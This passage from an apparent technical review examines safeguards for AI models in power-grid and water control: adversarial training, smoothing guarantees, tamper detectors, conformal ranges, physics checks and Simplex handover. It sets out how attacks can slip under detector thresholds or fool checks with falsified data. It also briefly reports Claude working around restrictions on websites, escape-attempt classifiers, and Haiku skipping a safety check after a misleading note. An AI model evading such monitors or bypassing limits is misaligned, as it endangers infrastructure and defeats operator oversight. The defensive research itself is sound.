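The evidence for time-series models is weaker. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) removed 392 features one at a time from an older version of Chronos, and every removal made the forecasts worse. But removing 64 features together from the last layer of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the input, improved the forecasts. Mishra suggests that these features help with other kinds of data but worsen forecasts on the test set, which records the state of electricity transformers.

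In Mishra's larger test on that layer, removing any one of 200 features raised the error by almost exactly the same amount, which would be odd if each feature did something different. The method may partly explain this, because Mishra replaced the model's internal numbers with the autoencoder's approximation of them, which could by itself raise the error by a constant amount. MacMillan and Ouellette avoided this problem by adding the approximation error back in. Mishra also could not label 82.8% of the features.

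For grid models, Jin and colleagues showed that a simple linear formula could estimate the total load on the system from LUMINA's internal numbers. They did not test how changing those numbers affected the answer, so the result shows that the information is present but not how the model uses it.

A fuller explanation of an answer would trace the circuit behind it, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as the components that produce a behaviour and the connections between them. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the strongest evidence for this approach comes from narrow tasks, such as completing a repeated pattern in text. Choosing a switching action is a much broader task. For now, internal analysis can help developers who have weeks to study a model, but it offers little to an operator on shift.

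### Whether explanations help people catch bad advice

An accurate explanation can still do harm. In Thapa and colleagues' scenario of the tampered manual, a perfect explanation would show the operator that the recommendation came from the manual, and an operator who trusts the manual would then be more confident in the bad advice. The explanation helps only if it leads someone to check the manual against another source.

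Thapa and colleagues argue that operators can lose effective control through automation bias (accepting automated advice without enough scrutiny), opaque recommendations and decisions made at machine speed, but they do not measure this. Hertel and colleagues did not test their explanations on grid operators. No published trials appear to measure whether explanations of a foundation model's output help control-room staff reject bad advice.

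Such a trial would have to count different kinds of mistake separately. Suppose staff receive 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and explanations make all advice more convincing. The numbers might look like this:

| Mistake | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong advice | 4 | 6 |
| Rejecting right advice | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 54 | 26 |

Explanations halve the total number of mistakes in this example, so they would look successful in a trial that reported only overall accuracy. But staff accept 50% more wrong advice, and in a control room one unsafe switching action can do far more harm than 30 unnecessary refusals.

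Time also limits what explanations can do. A six-minute wait is acceptable for a day-ahead forecast but not after a line has failed. At the alarm rate that NLR describes, the next alarm would arrive before Chronos-2 could finish one five-second explanation. In closed-loop use, nobody reads an explanation before the model acts, so explanations are useful only during design and in later investigations.

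### Models that are understandable by design

Some researchers conclude that explaining an opaque model afterwards is the wrong approach, and that high-stakes uses need models that people can understand directly. An additive model is one example. It calculates its output as

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

An engineer can plot each curve fᵢ and see how that input affects the answer. *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (2026) applies a version of this idea to neural networks that process grid data. The main argument for such models is that the explanation is the calculation itself, so it can't be unfaithful, but explanations of opaque models depend on assumptions like those that separated (2, 0) from (1, 1).

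The opposing view is that operators need evidence that a system works, and that tests and independent checks provide it more directly than explanations do. People rely on plenty of equipment without understanding how it works inside. An understandable model can also be fragile. The weighted-sum forecaster described earlier is completely transparent, yet an attacker could shift its forecast by 320 MW. A power-flow calculation can show that a recommendation would cause an overload, even if nobody knows why the model made it. Thapa and colleagues take a similar position. They include interpretability among their criteria for safe deployment, but say that the most effective defences are rarely changes to the model alone.

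The accuracy an operator gives up for transparency depends on the task. On TransnetBW's grid, a simple rule that repeated demand from the last day of the same type had an average error of 326 MW, about twice that of Chronos-2. In ChandraMohan's tests, however, Chronos-Bolt's advantage over simple rules was much smaller. When Jolotia and Pareek changed the grids, the DC approximation, whose assumptions can be stated in one sentence, often outperformed the pretrained solvers. The case for an understandable model is therefore strong in power-flow calculation, where conventional software is also available, and weaker in weather forecasting, where AI models are usually more accurate than the physics-based alternative.

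A randomised trial in a training simulator could do much to settle the dispute for control rooms. Four groups of working operators would handle the same cases, each group using either an opaque model alone, that model with explanations, that model with an independent check, or an understandable model. The cases should include tampered documents, false readings and unfamiliar grid conditions, and bad advice should be rare, as it would be in normal work. The trial would need about 80 decisions on unsafe advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of that advice from 40% to 20%. If each operator met only two cases with unsafe advice, each group would need at least 40 operators. That is more than many control rooms employ, so several utilities would probably have to take part.

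The trial should mainly measure the number of unsafe actions per 1,000 cases, because a model that is easier to understand but less accurate would give bad advice more often. It should also record how long decisions took and how much good advice staff refused. If the more understandable model led to fewer unsafe actions than the independent check, utilities would have a good reason to accept some loss of accuracy. If the check did at least as well, they could focus on checks instead and use explanations mainly to find faults and investigate accidents.

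## Training models to resist attack and detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers can train a model to resist attacks, or add a detector that warns staff when an input looks unfamiliar or false. Both approaches have worked to some extent in experiments with forecasting models and grid models. But training can reduce everyday accuracy, mathematical guarantees cover only small changes to the input, and even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the events it looks for are rare.

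### Training on attacked data

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to minimise its average error on past data. Adversarial training minimises the average error on the worst inputs that an attacker could produce within a perturbation budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

Here y is the true outcome, and the other symbols mean the same as in the attack on a forecaster. At each step, the software attacks the current model, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), and adjusts θ to reduce the error on the attacked inputs.

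Some of the clearest results for energy come from wind power. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023), Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues trained networks to forecast wind power for all of Germany and for ten individual wind farms. The attacker could change each forecast wind speed by about 0.5 metres per second, which should alter a real turbine's output by at most 10% of its capacity. The table gives the root-mean-square error as a percentage of installed capacity.

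| Model | Training | No attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Ordinary | 5.24% | 46.18% |
| Germany | Adversarial | 6.22% | 7.77% |
| Wind farms | Ordinary | 12.90% | 15.30% |
| Wind farms | Adversarial | 13.24% | 14.99% |

For every 1,000 MW of capacity, adversarial training cut the German model's error under attack from 462 MW to 78 MW, but raised its error without an attack from 52 MW to 62 MW. If damage is proportional to error, adversarial training reduces total damage once attacks affect more than about 2.5% of forecasts. An operator that expects fewer attacks might still use it, because one error of 462 MW can do more damage than many errors of 10 MW.

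The wind-farm models were much less vulnerable to begin with. They use a short series of wind speeds, while the German model uses maps of 8,500 values for each of five hours, so someone attacking the German model can combine the effects of many more small changes. Random noise barely changed the German model's error.

Attackers could still steer the German model to some extent after adversarial training. The training raised the model's scores from 0.10 or less to between 0.46 and 0.67 against attacks that pushed its forecast into a chosen range. A score of 1 means that an attack has no effect.

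Adversarial training also depends on how well the software finds the worst input, and PGD can miss it. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) describes attacks on an AI controller that manages voltage on a simulated 123-bus network. PGD reduced the controller's average reward, the score it had learned to maximise, by 181%, while a simpler attack that takes only one gradient step reduced it by 228%.

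Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, instead allowed attackers to make changes of any size that did not set off an attack detector, arguing that real attackers worry more about detection than about a fixed size limit. Fine-tuning forecasters against these attacks cut the error under attack by 5% for road traffic and 16% for river flow. Without an attack, the error rose by 6% for traffic but fell by 31% for river flow, so adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy on unaltered data.

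They also tested an attack that needs no access to the model. It multiplies all the readings by the same factor, chosen to keep the forecast error just below the detector's alarm threshold. On traffic data, it caused nearly four times as much error as PGD.

No one appears to have published a test of adversarial training on a large pretrained forecaster such as TimesFM, and Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work. The computation required is one obstacle. Heinrich and colleagues used 100 attack steps to prepare each training example, which means training takes roughly 100 times as much computation. Imgrund and colleagues think adversarial training would probably require too much computation for leading weather models or make them less accurate. Fine-tuning an existing model, as Anand and Pappas did, should require less computation.

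A developer can also look for a model's weak spots and add training data that covers them. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) describes a search for inputs that mislead CANOS-PF, one of the power-flow models that Sanghi and colleagues trained. The search succeeded in 64 of 90 cases, usually with changes to no more than two inputs. The paper suggests adding training examples with voltages near the limit that the attacks exploited.

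### Guarantees from averaging over noise

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing gives a guarantee even against attacks that nobody has tried, as long as they change the input by a small enough amount. It adds different random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, and combines the answers. A small change to the original input has little effect on the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change the combined answer much.

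Suppose a classifier predicts whether tomorrow's peak demand will exceed a utility's capacity. Smoothing adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each reading and takes the most common answer. If that answer has probability pA and the next most common has probability pB, no change smaller than this radius can alter the result:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. When there are only two possible answers, pB is 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) gives the formula in this form and credits the method to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

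If σ is 50 MW and 90% of the noisy copies give the answer "no", then R = 25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 64 MW. In practice, the software estimates pA from perhaps 1,000 copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong and each answer takes 1,000 runs of the model.

The radius limits the total size of the tampering, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The table compares the radius with the sizes of several kinds of tampering in 128 hourly readings. The last two rows use the smallest and largest budgets from Zhang and colleagues' attacks on pretrained forecasters, for rescaled demand with a standard deviation of 200 MW.

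| Tampering | Total size | Within the 64 MW radius? |
|---|---|---|
| One reading changed by 60 MW | 60 MW | Yes |
| All 128 readings changed by 5 MW | 57 MW | Yes |
| Last 32 readings changed by 50 MW | 283 MW | No |
| All 128 readings changed by 200 MW | 2,263 MW | No |

An attack outside the radius may still fail, but the guarantee no longer applies. To cover even the 283 MW attack with the same 90% majority, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 221 MW, which is more than the ordinary variation in demand. With that much noise, the classifier would probably not give the same answer 90% of the time.

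A forecaster produces a number, so there is no winning answer to protect. Smoothing instead averages the forecasts for the noisy copies, and the guarantee limits how far an attacker can move the average. If the forecast always lies between 0 and a capacity C, and g(x) is the smoothed forecast, then

g(x + δ) ≤ C × Φ(Φ⁻¹(g(x)/C) + ‖δ‖/σ)

Here ‖δ‖ is the total size of the change, and a matching formula gives the lower limit. For a 100 MW wind farm with a smoothed forecast of 50 MW, tampering can move the forecast only to between 46 and 54 MW if ‖δ‖ is a tenth of σ. If ‖δ‖ equals σ, the forecast could move anywhere between 16 and 84 MW, too wide a range to be much use.

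Certified forecasting exists in research. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, used smoothing to obtain theoretical guarantees for probabilistic forecasts, though they described such work as "still only at its beginning". *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) extended smoothing to forecasts of several related series, and *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) presents a certified anomaly detector.

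Weather models are further behind. Imgrund and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certifiably robust weather models were not yet available, and none seems to have appeared since. The number of inputs is a serious obstacle. Suppose a model takes five million values, and an attacker changes each by 7% of the usual error in the analysis, roughly as in the attack on GenCast. The combined size of the changes is 0.07 × √5,000,000, or about 157 times the usual error in one value. To guarantee resistance to a change that large with a 90% majority, smoothing would have to add noise about 120 times the usual error to every value, which would wipe out the weather pattern.

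### Guarantees for grid solvers

For a model that solves optimal power flow, developers can instead calculate limits on its outputs for a range of loads. Suppose one unit of a network computes max(0, 2a − b), where load a is between 40 and 50 MW and load b is between 30 and 50 MW. The smallest result is 2 × 40 − 50 = 30, and the largest is 2 × 50 − 30 = 70. Repeating this calculation through every layer gives a range for the flow on each line. If the highest flow in that range is below the line's rating, no combination of loads within the load range can make the model output a flow that overloads the line.

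The calculated range can be wider than the true one. If two units both output a, their difference is always zero, but a calculation that treats them separately gives a range from −10 to 10. More careful methods track how each output depends on the inputs.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) built such limits into training. Their method penalises the worst violation that could occur anywhere in the range of loads, whereas the physics penalties described earlier reduce violations in sampled cases. It substantially reduced worst-case violations on grids of 57 to 793 buses. They also report the first verification of all operating limits for large models of this kind, where verification means calculating how bad a violation could be, not proving that none can occur.

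The model's design affects what can be verified. One version predicts generator settings, and a conventional solver then works out the voltages. If the solver succeeds, the grid is guaranteed to balance, but the solver's repeated corrections prevent limits from being calculated in the standard way. The other version predicts every voltage directly, which makes the limits easier to calculate but can leave small imbalances between supply and demand. Both versions take only the loads as inputs, so a guarantee for one grid layout no longer applies when a line goes out of service.

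### Warnings about unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unlike the training data each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score might be based on the input's distance from the nearest training examples or on the model's own confidence. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of the alarms can be false even if the detector is very accurate.

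Suppose one hour in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar. The detector catches 99% of those hours and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. The share of alarms that are right is

(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 9%

In a year of 8,760 hours, the detector would catch nearly all of the roughly nine unfamiliar hours but also raise about 88 false alarms, so staff might soon learn to ignore it.

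Waiting for two alarms in a row would help if false alarms were independent. Two false alarms in a row would then occur less than once a year, while a storm or cold snap usually lasts long enough to trigger several alarms. But a harmless oddity, such as an unusual holiday, can also last for hours and set off the detector repeatedly.

Jolotia and Pareek's tests on new grids showed that an unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. A detector that examines only the inputs will miss it when new solar panels change demand at familiar temperatures, but a record of recent errors can reveal the change.

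### Detecting attacks, and attacks on detectors

Some detectors look specifically for tampering. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes one that relies on pretrained forecasters' ability to accept series of different lengths. It splits a series into several shorter ones, for example by taking every third reading from different starting points, and forecasts from each. The forecasts should be similar if the data is genuine, but they tend to differ after an attack because the attacker tuned the false readings to work together in the full series.

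One version of the detector missed only 1% of attacks when tested with TimesFM and demand data from northern Illinois. The researchers had set the threshold to produce false alarms on 1% of clean inputs, but the rate on new data was 3.9%. At one check an hour, that would mean about 340 false alarms a year instead of 88. Other ways of splitting the series gave false-alarm rates from 1.0% to 5.8%. Each test used only about 100 clean examples, so these rates are rough.

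*Detect, Repair and Audit* reports a detector that catches 96.2% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. In its test, 96.9% of alarms were correct, but attacks made up a large share of the test data. If only one hour in 1,000 were under attack, about 4% of alarms would be correct.

False alarms would matter less if software could repair suspicious data without disturbing staff. The same paper describes a repair step that finds a similar stretch of the customer's past data and uses it to decide how strongly to smooth the suspicious readings. In normal seasonal conditions, the repair removed 61.8% of the distortion and made the forecast noticeably worse in 2.1% of cases. During rare events, when false alarms seem most likely, it removed only 29.4% of the distortion and made the forecast noticeably worse in 9.7% of cases. For 45% of the suspicious inputs from rare events, the software found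 no close enough match and used a simple forecast instead.

Attackers can also target the detector. In *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) did this with pretrained image models such as OpenAI's CLIP. They changed ordinary images to move the model's internal numbers far from their original values, which made the OOD detector reject the images as unfamiliar. They also altered random noise until the detector accepted it as, for example, a picture of a dog. Attacks designed on one model often worked on another and didn't require the operator's data. The researchers assumed the operator had not fine-tuned the model.

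The first kind of attack could make a utility discard good data, and the second could make it trust false data. Later work on forecasters raises the same concern for meter readings, though these differ from images. In Anand and Pappas's electricity test, an attacker who stayed below the alarm threshold could raise the fine-tuned model's average error from 46 kW to 225 kW. The detector was a neural network, with a threshold that gave four or five false alarms a month. A simpler detector, which compared forecasts with later readings, limited the error to 108 kW and gave two or three false alarms a year.

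Anand and Pappas nevertheless judge the neural detector better, because it let the attacker cause less error per unit of tampering. An operator would probably care more about total error and false alarms, and the simpler detector did better on both. The comparison used only 50 test points.

Ma and colleagues also tested an attack that altered only 40% of the readings, and their detector missed 1% of these attacks. But the attack was not designed to make the shortened series agree. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could add that goal to the optimisation. Ma and colleagues argue that random choices in how the detector splits the series would make this difficult.

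### Ranges based on past errors

Conformal prediction takes a different approach to uncertainty. It uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new forecast, and it works with any forecaster, even one whose internal workings nobody understands. For a 90% range, a utility would:

1. Collect forecasts and outcomes that the developer did not use to train the model, say 99 of them.
2. Calculate the size of each error, ignoring whether the forecast was too high or too low.
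3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, q. With n past errors and a target miss rate α, the general rule is to take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Report each new forecast as a range from q below it to q above it.

This works because, if the new error comes from the same conditions as the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than q. This holds even if the errors don't follow a normal curve or the forecaster is inaccurate, although a poor forecaster will produce wide ranges.

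The guarantee holds on average over all conditions. Ranges that contained the true demand in 90.2% of ordinary hours but in none of the 20 hours of a cold snap would still be right about 90% of the time over the year. A utility could calculate separate ranges for very cold days, but it may have too few past examples of such days.

The 90% guarantee fails when conditions change. Suppose past errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 100 MW, so the 90% range extends about 164 MW either side of the forecast. If the standard deviation rises to 250 MW, that range covers only 0.66 standard deviations in each direction. It would then contain the true value 49% of the time, though the control room display would still label it a 90% range.

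### Ranges that adjust to new errors

Adaptive versions change the range as new errors come in. The simplest recalculates it from recent errors, such as those from the last 30 days. After the jump from 100 MW to 250 MW, an hourly forecaster using this method would need about 15 days to get back to 80% coverage, because the older, smaller errors would keep the range too narrow.

A faster method adjusts the range after every forecast:

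new q = old q + η × (miss − 0.1)

Here miss is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 20 MW, q grows by 18 MW after each miss and shrinks by 2 MW after each success. These changes balance when 10% of forecasts miss, so over a long period the range contains the true value about 90% of the time, even if conditions keep changing.

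In the same example, this method would take about 38 hours to return to 80% coverage and 66 hours to reach 85%. That is much faster than the 30-day window but still too slow for a 20-hour cold snap, which would end with coverage at about 72%. The range would then stay too wide for at least two more days, because it shrinks by no more than 2 MW an hour. A utility that forecast only the daily peak would need about 38 days to return to 80% coverage.

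Tripling η would cut the recovery time to about a third, but the range would jump by 54 MW after every miss, even in normal conditions. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a related method in 2021 that adjusts the target miss rate instead of the width. In 2022, Margaux Zaffran and colleagues used day-ahead electricity prices to test a version that combines several adjustment speeds, so the user doesn't have to choose one.

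These methods also depend on readings that no one has tampered with. If an attacker moved the forecast by 320 MW, as in the earlier weighted-sum example, the range would move with it. With normal errors of 100 MW, the range would then contain the true demand only about 6% of the time. An adaptive method would widen the range after the first few misses, unless the attacker could also falsify the meters that record actual demand.

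## Independent checks, limited authority and fallback

Some wrong outputs will get through even with better training and detection, so an operator can also design the surrounding system so that they do little harm. Software can check the model's output against the physics, access controls can limit what the model is able to do, a monitor can hand control to a simpler controller, and staff can run the equipment by hand. If each layer independently missed 10% of dangerous errors, all four together would miss one in 10,000. But the layers often share data, equipment or people, so they can fail together.

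### Checking an answer against the physics

Checking that a generator schedule is safe is much easier than finding the cheapest safe one. The operator runs an ordinary power-flow calculation with the model's proposed settings and compares the resulting voltages, line flows and generator outputs with their limits. A schedule that passes is feasible, though it may cost more than necessary.

An independent check has to test every operating limit. Jolotia and Pareek raised the load on a 2,000-bus grid to 10% above the most it could serve, so no valid schedule existed. The power-flow calculation still reached a solution from 60% of GridSFM's schedules because it let generators exceed their reactive-power limits. A check that tested only whether the calculation reached a solution would have accepted those schedules.

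Operators can check a language model's commands in a similar way. In TwinGridShield, Rafy's design, the agent has no credentials for the equipment and can propose only four actions: changing a generator's output, opening a line, disconnecting some load, or doing nothing. Software checks the command's format and then simulates its effect with the DC approximation. It releases the command only if the grid would stay connected and within its limits. Otherwise it leaves the grid unchanged, lists the limits the command would have broken and alerts a person.

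Rafy tested TwinGridShield on a 14-bus grid with 421 randomly generated unsafe commands. A format check alone released all 421, a filter for suspicious text released 210, and TwinGridShield released none. TwinGridShield's result was nearly guaranteed, because Rafy decided which commands were unsafe using the same grid model that TwinGridShield uses to check them.

A second, more informative test used a grid model that contained errors. When the lines' real ratings were 20% lower than the model's, TwinGridShield accepted 30% of the unsafe commands. For example, if a database lists a line at 125 MW but the line can carry only 100 MW, the software will approve a flow of 120 MW. When the loads had random errors of up to 20%, it accepted only 5.6% of unsafe commands, partly because some of the errors cancelled out.

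### Starting an exact solver from the model's answer

An operator who needs the cheapest schedule can give the model's answer to a conventional solver as a starting point (a "warm start"). The solver improves the answer step by step until it finds a solution or reports failure. The guarantee on the final schedule therefore comes from the solver, and a bad starting point mainly wastes time.

Bhan and colleagues measured the time saved on 100 test cases for each of four grids. The table shows how many steps the solver needed to finish 90% of the cases, first from the standard starting point and then from GridSFM's answer after fine-tuning. The last two columns show how many cases the solver finished within 600 steps when starting from GridSFM's answers.

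| Grid | Steps, standard start | Steps, fine-tuned GridSFM | Median speed-up | Solved, fine-tuned | Solved, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 buses | 101 | 68 | 1.3 times | 100 | 100 |
| 2,000 buses | 422 | 103 | 7.6 times | 100 | 99 |
| 6,470 buses | 233 | 340 | None | 98 | 81 |
| 10,000 buses | 295 | 87 | 3.3 times | 100 | 0 |

GridSFM's pretraining data included the two smaller grids but not the two larger ones. On the 6,470-bus grid, fine-tuning raised the number of cases solved almost to the 99 solved from the standard start, but it saved no time. The DC approximation was a worse starting point there, with only 69 cases solved.

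Each step took about half a second on the 10,000-bus grid, so the typical time fell from about 116 seconds to 35. Even when it started from the exact optimum, the solver needed about 26 steps, or 13 seconds, to confirm the answer, so no starting point could make it more than about nine times as fast. The 81-fold speed-up that Puech and colleagues report for GENCO applies only when the operator uses the model's answer directly.

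A failed warm start can also waste five minutes if the solver runs to its 600-step limit at half a second a step, and the operator then has to start again. Running the solver from both starting points at once avoids this delay but takes more computing power. If a slightly more expensive schedule is acceptable, the solver can look for a valid schedule close to GridSFM's answer rather than search for the cheapest one. On the 10,000-bus grid, this took 45 steps instead of 295, and the schedules cost 0.57% more.

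A quicker correction can leave large errors. In *A Hybrid GNN-LSE Method for Fast, Robust, and Physically-Consistent AC Power Flow*, Shamseldein (2025) applied three rounds of a linear correction to a neural network's answers. On grids of 33 and 69 buses, this almost eliminated the power imbalances and was about seven times as fast as the standard method. On a 118-bus grid, it was four times as fast, but the largest imbalance at any bus still averaged 548 MW.

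Shamseldein also ran five steps of the standard Newton–Raphson method, starting from the network's answers. This was slower than solving from scratch. Power balanced at every bus, but the voltage angles were wrong by an average of 8° to 25°, and Shamseldein concludes that the method can settle on a physically incorrect state. In the two smaller grids, which have no loops, the error was probably a shift of all the angles together, which has no physical effect. The voltage magnitudes there matched the correct solution, and in a grid without loops, correct magnitudes and balanced power determine the angle differences between buses. However, Shamseldein reports having corrected for such shifts.

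### When the check uses the same bad data

An attacker who falsifies the measurements can cause the model to propose an unsafe action and a physical check to approve it. Xia measured this problem on the simulated local grid described earlier, where operators of solar installations ask to export more power. An ordinary check estimates the current voltage, adds the rise the extra power would cause, and compares the total with the limit.

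Suppose the limit is 1.050 times the normal voltage, the true voltage is 1.042 times normal, and the extra power would add 0.012. The resulting voltage would be 1.054, so the check should reject the request. If false data lower the voltage estimate to 1.034, the check calculates 1.046 and approves the request.

Xia tested several checks on requests that would have raised the voltage just above the limit. Most of the attacks falsified the data from all the solar installations but could not change the readings of separate customer meters.

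| Check | Unsafe requests approved under attack |
|---|---|
| Estimated voltage, with a test for bad data | 95% |
| Same, after asking the solar installations for their voltages again | 94% |
| Same, plus a test of whether four independent meters agree with the estimate | 58% |
| Independent meter readings plus the predicted rise, with a small trial increase | 3% |

Asking again was almost useless because the attacker could repeat the lie. Comparing the meters with the estimate helped only partly, because the attacker needed only a small shift in the estimate, which ordinary meter error could hide. The last check worked much better because it started from the meter readings instead of the false estimate.

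Adding the same four readings to the grid's state estimator was less effective than using them directly in the check. The estimator balanced the readings against the false data, so it corrected only about a sixth of the attacker's shift. With both methods set to reject about the same share of safe requests, the check approved 32% of unsafe requests when it relied on the estimator and 8% when it used the readings directly.

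The check's prediction needs protection too. In one version of the attack, the solar installations reported they were already close to full output, so the check predicted they could add very little. This got 87% of unsafe requests past Xia's best check. Xia then changed the check to calculate the rise from the export limits the operator had set. After that, an attacker who could not see the meter readings got 20% through, and one who could see them got 23%.

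Errors in the grid's records also led to unsafe approvals, even without an attacker. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase of the three-phase grid, the best check still approved 12% of unsafe requests, compared with 42% for the ordinary check.

### Limits that the model cannot change

Instructions in a prompt are a weak limit because they work only if the model follows them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction. This is a good reason to enforce limits outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such limit, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person.

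Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for a system with restricted permissions, isolation from other systems, human approval and a way to undo changes. An assistant that only looks up outage records, for example, needs only read access. An attacker who took over this assistant could still mislead staff or extract confidential information, but could not use it to open a breaker.

An agent that has to act can use narrow tools, such as one that can only request an outage on a named line between two times, rather than one that can send any command to any device. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) recommends fixing each tool's inputs and units and leaving every physical calculation to a trusted solver. Software should then check that every number in the agent's answer came from a tool. This check would catch a line rating the model invented, but not a false rating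 a tool retrieved from a tampered manual.

A one-way data link, or data diode, uses hardware to ensure that data can travel only from the control network to the office. It can be a fibre-optic cable with only a transmitter on the control network's side and only a receiver on the office side. An assistant in the office can read live measurements and alarms but has no electronic route back to the equipment. This suits advisory use, though a malicious note in an alarm log could still reach the assistant, and an engineer could follow its bad advice in the control room.

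Xia also tested whether an external check has to be compulsory. Claude Haiku and Sonnet could submit a proposed action to the check and receive a digital token valid only for that action. In the voluntary version, the simulated grid carried out whatever the model submitted. In the compulsory version, the grid accepted only approvals with a matching token.

Haiku used the check in 93% of the voluntary runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making the check compulsory did not reduce their violations, because nearly all the remaining violations came from actions it had wrongly passed. But a simple script that never used the check caused 72 violations in the voluntary version and none in the compulsory one, where it could not get any action approved. The requirement is most useful when a model skips the check, as Haiku did twice after the misleading note in Xia's other test.

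### Handing over to a simpler controller

A model in a closed loop may issue commands too often for anyone to review each one. The Simplex design, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, handles this with two controllers and a monitor. A high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the equipment, while a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by. The monitor tracks the equipment's state and switches to the simple controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the equipment within its limits. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use.

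*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that this suits foundation models because the system's safety doesn't depend on the model being correct. The simple controller doesn't have to do everything the model does. In a water network, it might only keep each tank between two levels, even if electricity then costs more than it would with a model that pumped when power was cheap.

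In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested the design on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with its own generation. The main controller was a neural network trained by trial and error. To prove that the simple controller was safe, the researchers used a barrier certificate, a mathematical function that marks a boundary the system cannot cross while that controller is in charge. The monitor switches to the simple controller if the system could cross the boundary before the next check.

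The microgrid stayed safe even when the researchers attacked the neural network. The proof covers the simple controller and the switching rule, so in principle a foundation model could replace the neural network. No one appears to have published a test of this in infrastructure.

### The time budget for a filling tank

A handover works only if it is fast enough. Suppose a model controls the flow into a water tank, and an error makes the level rise by 2 cm a minute. The normal level is 0.5 m below the point where the tank overflows, so there are 50/2 = 25 minutes to stop the flow. The tank is safe if

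detection time + handover time + correction time < margin / rate of rise

Suppose an alarm sounds when the reported level has risen by 10 cm, an operator needs 10 minutes to respond and take over, and the inlet valve takes 5 minutes to close. Suppose also that the level keeps rising at full speed until the valve has closed. All times in the table are in minutes.

| Situation | Detection | Handover | Correction | Total | Time available |
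|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator takes over | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Operator, water rising twice as fast | 2.5 | 10 | 5 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Automatic handover, water rising twice as fast | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Operator, sensor reading 20 cm too low | 15 | 10 | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Automatic handover, sensor reading 20 cm too low | 15 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Either, sensor stuck at the normal level | Never | – | – | – | 25 |

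Limiting the model's authority gives everyone more time. If the pump's settings kept the water from rising faster than 1 cm a minute, the operator would have 50 minutes and need only 25.

A compromised sensor uses up the time available to respond before anyone knows there is a problem. If an attacker makes the sensor read 20 cm too low, the alarm sounds 10 minutes late and the tank overflows five minutes before the operator can close the valve. Automatic handover still works in that case, but if the reported level never changes, the monitor never hands over control. Xia points out that Simplex designs assume the monitor receives accurate data on the state of the system.

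A second sensor of the same type may not help. *GURU* cites experience in nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared failures is software faults that exist in every identical copy. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor rather than duplicates.

Engineers could fit the tank with a mechanical float switch 10 cm below the overflow point and wire it directly to the pump's power supply. With the water rising 2 cm a minute, the switch would cut the power five minutes before the tank would have overflowed, whatever the level sensor reported. Flow meters could give an earlier warning. If the tank's surface area is 100 m², a rise of 2 cm a minute means 2 m³ of extra water a minute. Unless the attacker had falsified their readings too, the meters would show a net inflow of 10 m³ after five minutes, even though the reported level had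 not changed.

The model should not be able to disable the float switch. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), lists bypassing safety processes among the significant risks of using AI in operational technology.

### Routine approval and fading skills

Human approval is a weak safeguard if people have too much to approve. If an agent makes 300 proposals during a 12-hour shift, an operator with no other work has an average of 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper review takes five minutes, the operator can complete at most 144 and will have to approve or reject the rest with little scrutiny. This arithmetic makes Thapa and colleagues' hypothetical case of the tired operator more believable.

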